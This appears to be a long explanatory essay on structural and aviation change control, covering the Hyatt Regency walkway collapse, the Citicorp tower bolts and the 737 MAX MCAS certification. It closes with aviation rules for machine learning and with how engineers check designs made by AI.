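If two people hang from a rope by their hands, one above the other, each pair of hands holds up one person. If the lower person instead hangs from a second rope tied to the upper person's waist, the main rope still carries two people, but the upper person's hands now have to hold both. The nuts under the hotel's fourth-floor beams were in the same position as the upper person's hands.

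The forces, given here in kips as for the Florida bridge, work in the same way. For one fourth-floor span, NBS calculated a design load of about 40.6 kips, made up of 16.5 for the walkway's own weight and 24.1 for a dense crowd. Each crosswise beam carries half of the span on either side of it, which adds up to one full span, and shares that load between two rods. Each connection between beam and rod therefore has to carry

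40.6 ÷ 2 = 20.3 kips.

If the rod is continuous, the second-floor walkway's load goes straight into it, and the fourth-floor nut carries only its own walkway's 20.3 kips. With two rods, the lower one pulls down on the fourth-floor beam with roughly another 20.3 kips, so the fourth-floor nut has to carry both loads, which NBS put at 40.7 kips.

The upper part of the rod carries 40.7 kips in both arrangements, so an engineer who checked only the rods would have found no difference. That may be why the change looked harmless.

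### Too weak from the start

NBS tested replicas of the connection and pieces of beam from the wreckage, and estimated from the results that the six fourth-floor connections could hold an average of 18.6 kips each. The steel design rules behind the city's building code implied a safety factor of at least 1.67, so each connection should have been able to hold at least 1.67 × 40.7, or about 68 kips.

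According to the test results, the connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the code implied even with continuous rods. The fabricator therefore did not ruin a sound design, as people often say.

| Fourth-floor connection | Continuous rod, as approved | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load (kips) | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Strength the code implied (kips) | 33.9 | 68 |
| Strength estimated from tests (kips) | About 20.5 | About 18.6 |
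| Actual strength as a share of what the code implied | About 60% | About 27% |
| Greatest load on the night (kips) | About 10 | 21.4 |

With the approved continuous rods, a full crowd would have loaded the connection to nearly its full strength. But the walkways were far from full that night. NBS estimated that they held at most 63 people, based on a television crew's tape of part of the atrium from a few minutes before the collapse. Those people added no more than 2.5 kips to the most heavily loaded connection, which was already carrying 18.9 kips of the walkways' own weight. With continuous rods, that connection would have carried about 10 kips and the one below it about 11.5, so both would probably have held.

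As built, the walkways could barely support themselves. At two of the six connections, the weight of the structure alone exceeded the average strength NBS estimated. If any one connection failed, the others could not take up its load, so all of them would fail. NBS also concluded that shaking from the dancing had no significant effect.

The third-floor walkway is further evidence that the fault came before the change. It had only one set of rods, so the change did not affect it, and it stayed up. But it was wider and heavier than the other two, and its connections had only about 53% of the strength the code implied. If Havens had kept the continuous rods, the third-floor walkway would have been the weakest of the three.

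Besides the change to the rods, other late changes added weight to the walkways. Five days after the date on the walkways' structural drawings, the architects and the city agreed to enclose the steel in plasterboard for fire protection. The plasterboard made up about 13% of a typical span's weight. NBS could not tell whether anyone had revised the structural details to allow for it. Builders later spread a layer of sand and cement on the decks to level them, and the finished spans were about 8% heavier than an engineer would have calculated from the drawings.

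An opinion piece in STRUCTURE magazine (2014) argues that the collapse was a case of "no design" because no structural engineer ever designed the connections. NBS asked for the original design calculations and could not get them. The missing calculations prove little on their own, since firms gave NBS documents voluntarily and many were facing lawsuits. The connection itself is better evidence, because it had no stiffeners or plates to spread the force of the nut, and any engineer who calculated that force would probably have added them.

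### How the connection got past everyone

Most later accounts of the events before the collapse rely on *Chronology and Context of the Hyatt Regency Collapse* (Luth, 2000). Luth warns that the litigation kept many of the facts from the public, and that some did not come out even in court. *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (Bernhardt, 2016) identifies the missed opportunities in Luth's chronology.

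The owner wanted the hotel quickly, so construction often began on parts that the engineers had not finished designing. Early on, the first project engineer and the senior designer, who both knew the design intent, left the structural engineering firm, Gillum-Colaco. Their successors had to work out that intent from incomplete drawings.

Engineers in Kansas City customarily left the design of ordinary steel connections to the fabricator, but this connection was unusual, and the standard manual of steel construction contained nothing like it. The fabricator, Havens, passed its unfinished shop drawings to an outside firm of detailers. The drawings showed the connection with no loads marked and no note asking anyone to design it, so the detailer assumed an engineer had already designed it.

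Havens said it had telephoned the engineers and obtained their approval for the change to two rods, but the engineers denied receiving any such call. In Luth's chronology, the engineers' project manager approved the change on condition that Havens submit a formal request, which Havens never did. A Missouri court later found that the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, had approved the change and recommended it to the architect without confirming that it was acceptable. None of these accounts describes anyone calculating the new load on the connection.

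The walkway shop drawings date from January and February 1979. They carry the review stamps of the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect, but this did not mean that three engineers had checked the connection. A technician reviewed the drawings for Gillum-Colaco, and the court found that Duncan never reviewed them, although the firm's policies required it.

The technician asked a useful question about the strength of the steel in the rods, and the project manager answered from memory. According to Bernhardt, the engineers had intended a stronger steel than the fabricator used. The load on the rods was 40.7 kips. As built, they could safely carry about 21, and the intended steel would have raised that to about 35. The nuts pulled through the beams before the rods could fail, because the rods had a safety factor, so the rods did not cause the collapse. But an engineer who looked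 up the answer would have had to compare the rod with its load, and might then have wondered what was holding the nut.

Inspectors also missed the problem. The owner's testing firm examined bolted connections in August 1979 but reported that it could not reach the hanging walkways.

That October, part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of faulty erection at its sliding supports. Gillum-Colaco checked its design of the roof, and the question about the rod steel came up again, but nobody pursued it. On 30 October the architect noted in the site log that fitters were "refusing to work" on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment from the team inspecting the atrium connections, though NBS does not record what the comment was. According to the engineering.com chronology *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, the engineers assured the owner and architect during October and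 November that the whole atrium was safe.

The engineer of record, Jack Gillum, had asked three times for someone from the firm to be on site. Bernhardt thinks a structural engineer on site might finally have noticed the connection. That seems plausible, because the change was easy to see in the finished walkway, where two rods came out of each end of the beam instead of the one shown in the approved drawings.

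### Who answered for it

In February 1984, Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint against Duncan, Gillum and their firm. An administrative judge found both engineers guilty of gross negligence and misconduct, and both lost their licences. A grand jury had found no evidence of a crime. Victims and their families received more than $100 million in damages.

The engineers appealed, and the court upheld the discipline. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* quotes the court's finding that Duncan had shown "conscious indifference" to a professional duty that an engineer cannot delegate. Gillum had put his seal on the drawings without making sure the structure was sound. An engineer may thus let a fabricator design a connection but remains responsible for the result.

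One professional society was more lenient. US Deadly Events' *1981 — July 17, Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse, Kansas City, MO* reproduces an account in which the society's board found an engineer "vicariously responsible" but not grossly negligent and suspended the engineer's membership for three years.

The opinion piece in STRUCTURE magazine blames only the structural engineers. They deserve most of the blame, but the fabricator changed the load on a connection without written approval, and a formal request might have prompted someone to do the calculation.

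### Bolts instead of welds at Citicorp

The engineers of the Citicorp tower in New York found a dangerous change to its design before it did any harm. The 59-storey building, which opened in 1977, stands on a central core and four huge columns, one at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. Diagonal steel braces carry much of the wind load down to the columns.

William LeMessurier, the structural engineer, had specified welded joints in the braces. The steel contractor proposed bolts, which were cheaper and strong enough for the calculated loads, and LeMessurier's office agreed. LeMessurier learned of the change only in 1978, after the building was in use. Around the same time, questions from a student led him to calculate the effect of wind blowing against the corners of the tower. The original calculations, like the city's code, had covered only wind blowing squarely against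 the sides.

LeMessurier calculated that a corner wind raised the wind force in some of the braces by 40%, but raised the pull on their bolts by 160%. The pull on the bolts rose more because the building's weight compresses the braces, and the bolts resist only the part of the wind's pull that exceeds this compression. For example, if the wind pulls with a force of 400 and the weight pushes back with 300, the bolts carry 100. If the wind's pull rises by 40% to 560, the bolts carry 260.

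A full-strength weld would have been about as strong as the brace itself, so it could have taken the extra force, but the bolts could not. From August to October 1978, welders worked at night to attach thick steel plates over more than 200 of the joints. Few people outside the project knew how serious the problem was until Joe Morgenstern described it in *The New Yorker* in 1995.

Writers have since disputed parts of this account, including who the student was. Eugene Kremer argued in 2002 that the engineers and owners had misled the public by playing down the danger. In 2019 researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as NBS is now called, studied a tower of the same form and found that corner winds were no more severe for it than winds against the sides. If they are right, the building was in less danger than LeMessurier believed, but his office had approved the bolts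 without considering corner winds.

In both buildings, the change was dangerous because of an earlier omission. The new rods at the Hyatt doubled the load on a connection that nobody had designed. At Citicorp, nobody had considered corner winds, and the bolts removed spare strength that would have compensated for this. An engineer who reviews a change should therefore recheck the original part as well, rather than assume it was sound.

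### How a change goes back through approval

The British procedure for highway structures makes it hard to approve a structural change informally. It would not apply to a hotel, but its rules on changes would suit almost any structure. Standards for Highways sets out the following steps:

1. If the design or construction departs from the Approval in Principle, that approval is no longer valid.
2. A revised approval must show every addition and deletion, and cite the original by date. The designer and the checker both sign it before it goes to the approving authority.
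3. During construction, the works examiner must tell the authority about any amendment with structural implications.
4. The amendment goes into an addendum to the approval, and the parties revise their certificates to cover it.
5. As with the sixty-metre bridge, the authority must accept any addendum for a changed erection method before erection begins, and the final compliance certificate before the public uses the structure.

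The first step might not have caught the change at the Hyatt, because an Approval in Principle and its general arrangement drawing may not show the details of a single connection. The revised certificates would have been a better safeguard. The checker would have had to certify the two-rod arrangement, and would have found a load of 40.7 kips with a few minutes of calculation.

The procedure also depends on someone recognising that a change has structural implications. A fabricator can see replacing one long rod with two short ones as a matter of convenience, and the engineer of record in Florida did not see retightening the rods as a change at all. It is safer for the contractor to record every change and for the designer to decide which ones matter. On a large project this means a lot of paperwork, but most entries would take the designer only a minute.

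The authority may accept an interim certificate instead of the final one so that a road can open before the as-built drawings are ready. This is reasonable if only the paperwork is late. But an unapproved change would be easiest to see in the as-built drawings, so someone should still compare them with the approved drawings when they arrive.

### Reviewing shop drawings

Bernhardt describes the review of shop drawings as a way to make sure that the fabricator has understood the design, and warns against relying on it to find the designer's own errors. The reviewer should know the design well and understand structural engineering. At the Hyatt, however, the shop drawings were the engineers' best remaining chance to notice that the connection had no design behind it. A good review can serve both purposes if the reviewer works in this order:

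- **Compare the two sets of drawings.** The reviewer marks every difference from the approved drawings, including those that look like improvements.
- **Find the calculation for each connection.** The reviewer writes its page number beside the connection. If there is no calculation, the drawing goes back to the designer.
- **Follow the load.** For each difference, the reviewer sketches the part on its own, with every force that pushes or pulls on it, and compares the total with the figure in the calculation.
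- **Answer questions from documents.** If someone asks about a steel grade, the reviewer looks it up and records where the answer came from.

The first step would have revealed the second rod, and the second step would have blocked the drawing even if Havens had kept the continuous rods. A stamp should also identify who did the review and what they looked at. The stamps at the Hyatt did not show that a technician had done the engineers' share of the work.

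The designer can make the review easier by giving the fabricator the right information. When another firm designs part of a highway structure, Standards for Highways suggests that the main designer can set performance requirements for it, such as the loads it must carry and how far it must be able to move. If the sketch of the Hyatt connection had included a load, the detailer could have checked the connection against that load.

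### What builders need to be told

Builders need to know the design intent in order to protect it. Standards for Highways requires the Approval in Principle to include the designer's assumptions about construction and a list of hazards, but only those hazards that an experienced contractor would not notice or that need special attention. This limit is sensible because an unusual warning is easy to overlook in a long list of obvious ones.

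A warning is most useful on the drawing, next to the part it concerns. On the Hyatt drawings, a short note beside the fourth-floor nut would have been enough: "This nut supports the fourth-floor walkway only. Design load 20.3 kips. Do not hang anything else from this beam." A fitter can see that a second rod breaks that instruction without knowing how to calculate the load.

The drawing should also identify any part whose failure would bring down the rest, and any detail that still needs a design, with the name of whoever must produce it. If a structure is stable only once complete, builders need to know which supports must stay in place and until when.

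Designers cannot foresee every change, so builders also need a way to recognise dangerous changes that the drawings do not cover. Builders could have caught most of the changes described so far by asking a few simple questions.

| Question for the builder | A change it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Does anything now hang from, rest on or push against a part that did not support it before? | The second set of rods at the Hyatt |
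| Has a joint changed type, or a part changed size or material? | The bolts at Citicorp; the weaker rod steel at the Hyatt |
| Does the change add weight? | The plasterboard and the levelling layer at the Hyatt |
| Does it tighten, loosen or remove something that is already carrying load? | The bolts that workers removed at Melbourne |

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the work should stop until the designer and checker have both replied in writing. The builder only has to answer the questions, not judge whether the change is dangerous. The reply should include the new load and the capacity of the part, because a builder who is told only "approved" cannot tell whether anyone has done the calculation.

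Small changes can also add up. A reviewer might reasonably accept the plasterboard one month and the levelling layer the next, since neither would overload a properly designed walkway. Someone has to keep a running total of the added weight and compare it with the figure in the original calculations. The same problem arises outside construction, for example when Boeing expanded the role of a flight-control function on the 737 MAX late in its development.

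Builders also need to be able to reach someone who can stop the work. The fitters at the Hyatt were right to refuse to go onto the fourth-floor walkway, but the surviving documents don't show that anyone did more than note their refusal in the architect's log. A site can avoid this by treating any refusal to work on safety grounds as a design question that stays open until an engineer answers it with a calculation for the part as built.

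## Certification when the authority relies on the manufacturer

An American airliner may not carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified that its design meets the safety regulations. The FAA does not examine most of the design itself, and the manufacturer's own employees do much of that work on the FAA's behalf. On the Boeing 737 MAX, both these employees and the FAA missed the danger in a late change to the flight controls, and 346 people died in two crashes.

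### From application to type certificate

A large certification project often takes about five years. It goes through seven steps:

1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. The regulations in force on that date normally apply.
2. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on the certification basis, the list of regulations the design has to meet. The FAA adds special conditions for features that the regulations do not cover.
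3. For each regulation, the manufacturer proposes a means of compliance, such as a calculation, an inspection or a flight test. If a point is new or disputed, the two sides record their positions in an issue paper. They must close every issue paper before certification.
4. In the safety assessment, engineers list the ways each system could fail, classify how bad each failure would be, and show that the worst ones are rare enough.
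5. The manufacturer tests the parts, the systems and then the whole aircraft. Official test flights follow once the FAA has authorised them.
6. For each regulation, someone acting for the FAA examines the evidence and makes a finding that the design complies.
7. The FAA issues the type certificate. The factory and each finished aircraft need separate certificates.

Steps 2 and 3 serve much the same purpose as the British Approval in Principle. But for a large bridge, the outside checker also signs that document, while only the manufacturer and the FAA negotiate the terms for an aircraft.

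Most airliners are modified versions of older ones. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), and the FAA had certified the original in 1967. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and any parts the changes affect, comply with the regulations, but it does not have to reassess the rest. It may also meet older versions of some regulations if meeting the current ones would be impractical or add little safety. The MAX's system for alerting pilots, for example, did not meet every part of the latest rule.

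After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concludes that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. The team thought the rule was inadequate because it let Boeing present each change separately and did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes interacted.

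### Matching the rigour to the failure

The classification in step 4 determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. A catastrophic failure would probably destroy the aircraft. A hazardous one could seriously injure or kill a few people, or leave the pilots barely able to cope. A major failure adds significantly to the pilots' workload, and a minor one is a nuisance.

Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor will fail from its service record. They cannot do this for new software, which fails because of mistakes in its design. Testing a program for a billion hours would take one computer about 114,000 years. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, therefore sets objectives for how developers write and verify a program, and the number depends on the worst failure the program could cause. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives these counts:

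| Worst failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | No calculation needed | D | 26 | 5 |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 | 0 |

Other published tables list 30, 18, 5 and 2 objectives that need independence at the first four levels, three fewer at each level. On either count, level A has twelve more of these objectives than level B, though it has only two more objectives overall.

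Under DO-178C, independence means that the person who verifies an item did not produce it, as Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains. In American nuclear design verification, the verifier may work in the same organisation as the designer, whereas IEC 61508 can require a separate organisation.

The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Suppose a program moves part of the tail only if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. At level C, the tests must run every line of code, which a single test with all three conditions true might do. Level B also requires a test in which the program does not move the tail. Level A requires developers to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes four tests: one with all three conditions true, and three with a different condition false each time.

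If nobody had written a requirement for the program to check that its sensor was working, none of these tests would reveal the omission. DO-178C mainly protects against programmers departing from the specification. It also takes the software level from the safety assessment, so if engineers underestimate how serious a failure would be, they will verify the software less thoroughly.

### Why the FAA delegates its findings

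American law lets the FAA delegate findings to qualified private individuals. Under the current arrangement for large manufacturers, called Organization Designation Authorization, the company runs a unit of its own engineers who make findings for the FAA. The FAA decides which findings to keep for itself and supervises the rest.

Most aviation authorities delegate certification work to manufacturers, and they have good reasons. Designing a new airliner produces far more documents than a government office could read, and the people who best understand a new wing or flight computer usually work for the company that designed it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the authority stays closely involved.

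One objection is that these engineers decide whether their employer's product passes, while their salaries and promotions depend on a company that loses money when certification runs late. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated engineers who replied had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that anyone approved a bad design, but the technical review also found signs of undue pressure, as had the FAA's own interviews with the engineers.

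Delegation can also leave the authority knowing too little to supervise. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, for all of Boeing's airliner programmes. Each programme had two of the office's technical staff, and some were new to the work. Boeing engineers had to try to settle difficult questions inside the company before taking them to the FAA, and had to file a summary of any conversation with the agency.

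The FAA first delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and it delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept safety documents for a new flight-control function called MCAS but later delegated those too.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like the previous 737 so that pilots could move to it without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

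But the MAX had larger engines, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose was high, the engines produced extra lift that tended to push it higher. The pilot's control column would then feel lighter when it should have felt heavier. MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

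In Boeing's original design, MCAS worked only in fast, tightening turns that airline pilots almost never make. It activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the turning force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the MAX also handled badly at low speed when close to a stall, the point at which the wing loses lift, so it extended MCAS to cover this. The turning force is weak at low speed, so Boeing removed that condition. The tail also has less effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

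Each step was a reasonable answer to the problem the engineers faced. Together, the steps produced a function that could act in ordinary flight, with four times the movement, on a single signal. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. An earlier version on Boeing's military tanker compared two.

The Changed Product Rule helped to hide this weakness because it covered only changes and the areas they affected. Boeing had not altered the sensors since the previous 737, and although MCAS relied on them, it did not affect them. As with the beams at the Hyatt, a change made an old part much more important, and nobody checked whether that part was good enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change".

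### The safety assessment

Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the larger role of MCAS. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, shortly before the official test flights, too late to influence the design. The details were in Boeing's internal papers. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents they received which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

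Some of the arithmetic was also doubtful. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS movement as hazardous in certain flight conditions, so the limit was one in 10 million flight hours. The assessment assumed that the aircraft would be in those conditions only a thousandth of the time, which gives

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

On this reasoning, the system could fail once in 10,000 hours, or roughly every three years on a busy airliner, and still pass. The review team objected that the figure of a thousandth came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation. Without that figure, the system would have had to be a thousand times as reliable.

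The classification mattered even more than the arithmetic, because FAA guidance does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had classed the movement as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor. Boeing chose a lower class because it expected the pilots to step in.

### Four seconds

FAA guidance tells test pilots to allow one second to recognise a fault and three more before they react. Boeing used the resulting four seconds as a prediction of what airline pilots would do. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

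4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which a pilot could easily overcome.

But a test pilot knows which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second figure. In a NASA experiment, working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. In ten seconds, the later version of MCAS would have moved the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA.

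The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of the fault also left out the other alarms that a false angle-of-attack reading sets off, including violent shaking of the control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. They did not show how hard it would be to deal with repeated MCAS commands. If a pilot corrected the nose with the electric trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and could then start over. The FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and these repeated commands as the first two safety issues that Boeing had to fix.

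Pilots were unlikely to recognise the fault because Boeing had removed MCAS from the draft of their operating manual. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed did not fully understand MCAS either.

### The two crashes

Three crews faced this fault in airline service, and two of them lost their aircraft.

In October 2018, mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a second-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. They landed safely but did not fully report what had happened. The following morning, 29 October, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times and then handed over to the first officer,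 whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the sea about twelve minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. These included the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots and the missing description of MCAS, but also the faulty repair, poor maintenance records and weak teamwork in the cockpit.

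Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. In December it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and one of its sensors failed almost at once. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as the new instructions required. They then had to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but could not move it because the aircraft was flying too fast and was too far out of balance. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). The FAA grounded the MAX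 three days later.

The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that it was a cause but complained that the investigators had written too little about the crew, who had left the engines at high power. Better flying might have saved both aircraft. But the safety assessment depended on ordinary pilots handling this fault in a few seconds, so the crews' failure to do so is also evidence against the assessment.

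### Who knew what, and how Boeing and the FAA replied

PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that Boeing had withheld key information. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less blunt, describing the FAA as "not completely unaware" of MCAS but informed of it in fragments, through separate groups. The review's members believed that a fully informed FAA would probably have demanded an issue paper, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. Writing that paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

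The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further and accused Boeing of concealment. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) refers to "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary had judged the certification system effective and wanted to keep delegation.

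Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress in October 2019 that the company had made mistakes. After the House report, Boeing said it had learned hard lessons and strengthened its safety work. The FAA said it would work with the committee on improvements and was already changing its procedures. Boeing and the FAA had maintained that the MAX complied with the regulations. They were largely right, which the committee's staff took as a sign that the regulations were inadequate.

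In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only pilot who stood trial. A judge dismissed the case against Boeing in November 2025, at the government's request.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after a board of independent experts had evaluated the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can no longer overpower the pilot's control column. Pilots also have to train for the fault in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had tried hard to avoid.

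### Delegation since the 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the controls without a command from the pilot, and about changes to it.
- For critical design features, the FAA may not delegate a finding until it has itself reviewed the assumptions about how people will respond.
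- The FAA must approve each engineer who makes findings on its behalf. Those engineers may contact the FAA directly, and a supervisor who interferes with them can face a penalty.

The first two rules directly target what went wrong with MCAS. The third does less to limit financial pressure on the engineers, because they still work for the manufacturer. An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit and made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish an engineer through pay or the order of layoffs.

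Other reforms took longer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to speed up a revision of its main rule on system safety, which an advisory group had recommended in 2001. The FAA published the revised rule in August 2024.

Boeing's engineers still make findings for the FAA, which renewed the company's authorisation for three years in May 2025. The FAA took the separate task of inspecting each finished aircraft away from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Since September 2025 it has let Boeing certify some of these aircraft again, with the company and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks.

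### Rules for machine learning

The standards Boeing used assume that engineers can specify what a system should do and then trace every line of code back to that specification. This does not work for machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics firm, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can exercise a whole neural network. Such a test would achieve 100% coverage but show almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

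The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is replacing several old requirements with what it calls learning assurance. Developers must show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained model works on data it was not trained on.

| Conventional requirement | Why it fails for a trained model | What EASA expects instead |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements for each behaviour | The model picks up its behaviour from data | A defined range of operating conditions, and data that represent them |
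| Tracing code to requirements | Nobody can say what a single number in the network is for | Records of the data and training that produced each version |
| Tests that cover all the code | One test exercises the whole network | Tests on separate data, limits on the expected error, and trials with disturbed inputs |
| Engineers who can read the program's logic | The logic is buried in millions of numbers | Explanations for engineers and for pilots, with extra safeguards where these fall short |

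The old standards still apply to the ordinary software that runs the trained model on the aircraft. Developers must also show that the model behaves the same way there as it did on the computers that trained it.

In November 2025, EASA published its formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would write these general rules into the regulations for each part of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on more autonomous systems and on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The following month, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation law to simplify how the AI rules apply.

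The proposal does not allow a system to keep learning in service, so any update has to go through change control. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will also not at first accept machine learning in items at level A or B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

A rough calculation suggests why those levels are so hard to reach. If a model passes *n* representative tests without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below

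3 ÷ *n*.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes three billion, and every test has to resemble real flying. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military aircraft, thinks nobody can yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation". That means surrounding the model with conventional parts that limit the harm it can do, much as a second sensor would have limited MCAS.

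The FAA is working case by case. It has agreed with the avionics firm Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes, a level D function whose advice the pilot can ignore. The two agencies also disagree about evidence. A joint standard that European and American engineers are drafting focuses on how developers build a model, and the FAA worries that it includes too little about the finished product. The FAA wants figures for the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly. The history of the MAX partly supports the FAA's view, since Boeing had followed most of the required process.

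The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that systems nobody can understand are unsuitable for safety-critical work.

EASA treats AI tools used on the ground differently from AI on board. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) proposes that a ground tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies all its output. People who rely on the output without that check would first have to show that the tool is trustworthy, with more evidence where the risk is greater.

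## What can check a design made by AI

EASA's proposal for ground tools works only if someone can fully verify the output. For an AI's design, the verifier could be a human engineer or another AI model. A program can verify some claims about the design by checking a mathematical proof, and for some products people can test the product itself instead of analysing the design.

### Engineers as checkers

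Professional bodies have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. NCSEA, the American council of structural engineers' associations, advised in July 2025 that no regulations dealt specifically with engineers' use of AI. It said that engineers remain responsible for the design and must validate every output, whether it comes from an AI, an intern or ordinary software.

Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, published in July 2026, matches the amount of checking to the risk. If an AI only tidies the wording of a report, a basic review is enough. If it drafts a technical summary, a competent engineer should compare the summary with known data or calculations. Uses that influence design decisions or safety-critical parts need formal verification and validation, a clear trail back to the data and assumptions, and an independent review. Any design that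 a restricted AI produced for construction would fall into this last group.

Engineers Europe also says that engineers should approve only work they understand well enough to justify. Under this rule, an engineer would have to reject an unusual AI-designed joint that seemed to work if no engineer could explain why.

*Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering* (Naser, 2026) compares two imaginary engineers who produce identical steel connections with the help of machine learning. One checks the program's forces by hand, states which steels and connection types the program is valid for, and leaves a file that would let any competent engineer repeat the design without the program. The other copies the sizes from a vendor's website, spot-checks a few, and cites the vendor's claim of 95% reliability. If that meant one connection in twenty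 was wrong, a building with 200 connections would have ten bad ones.

Naser thinks a court could treat the second design as a defective product and accuse the engineer of merely stamping someone else's plans. Naser is an engineer giving a legal opinion, and cites no ruling on such a case. But an independent checker would need the first engineer's file too, so it is worth asking for regardless of how courts rule.

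Naser also argues that owners and authorities should know when machine learning has shaped a design, because they might ask for more checks. Under the British procedure, an authority could move an AI's design into a stricter checking category, but it has no reason to do so if nobody tells it that an AI was involved.

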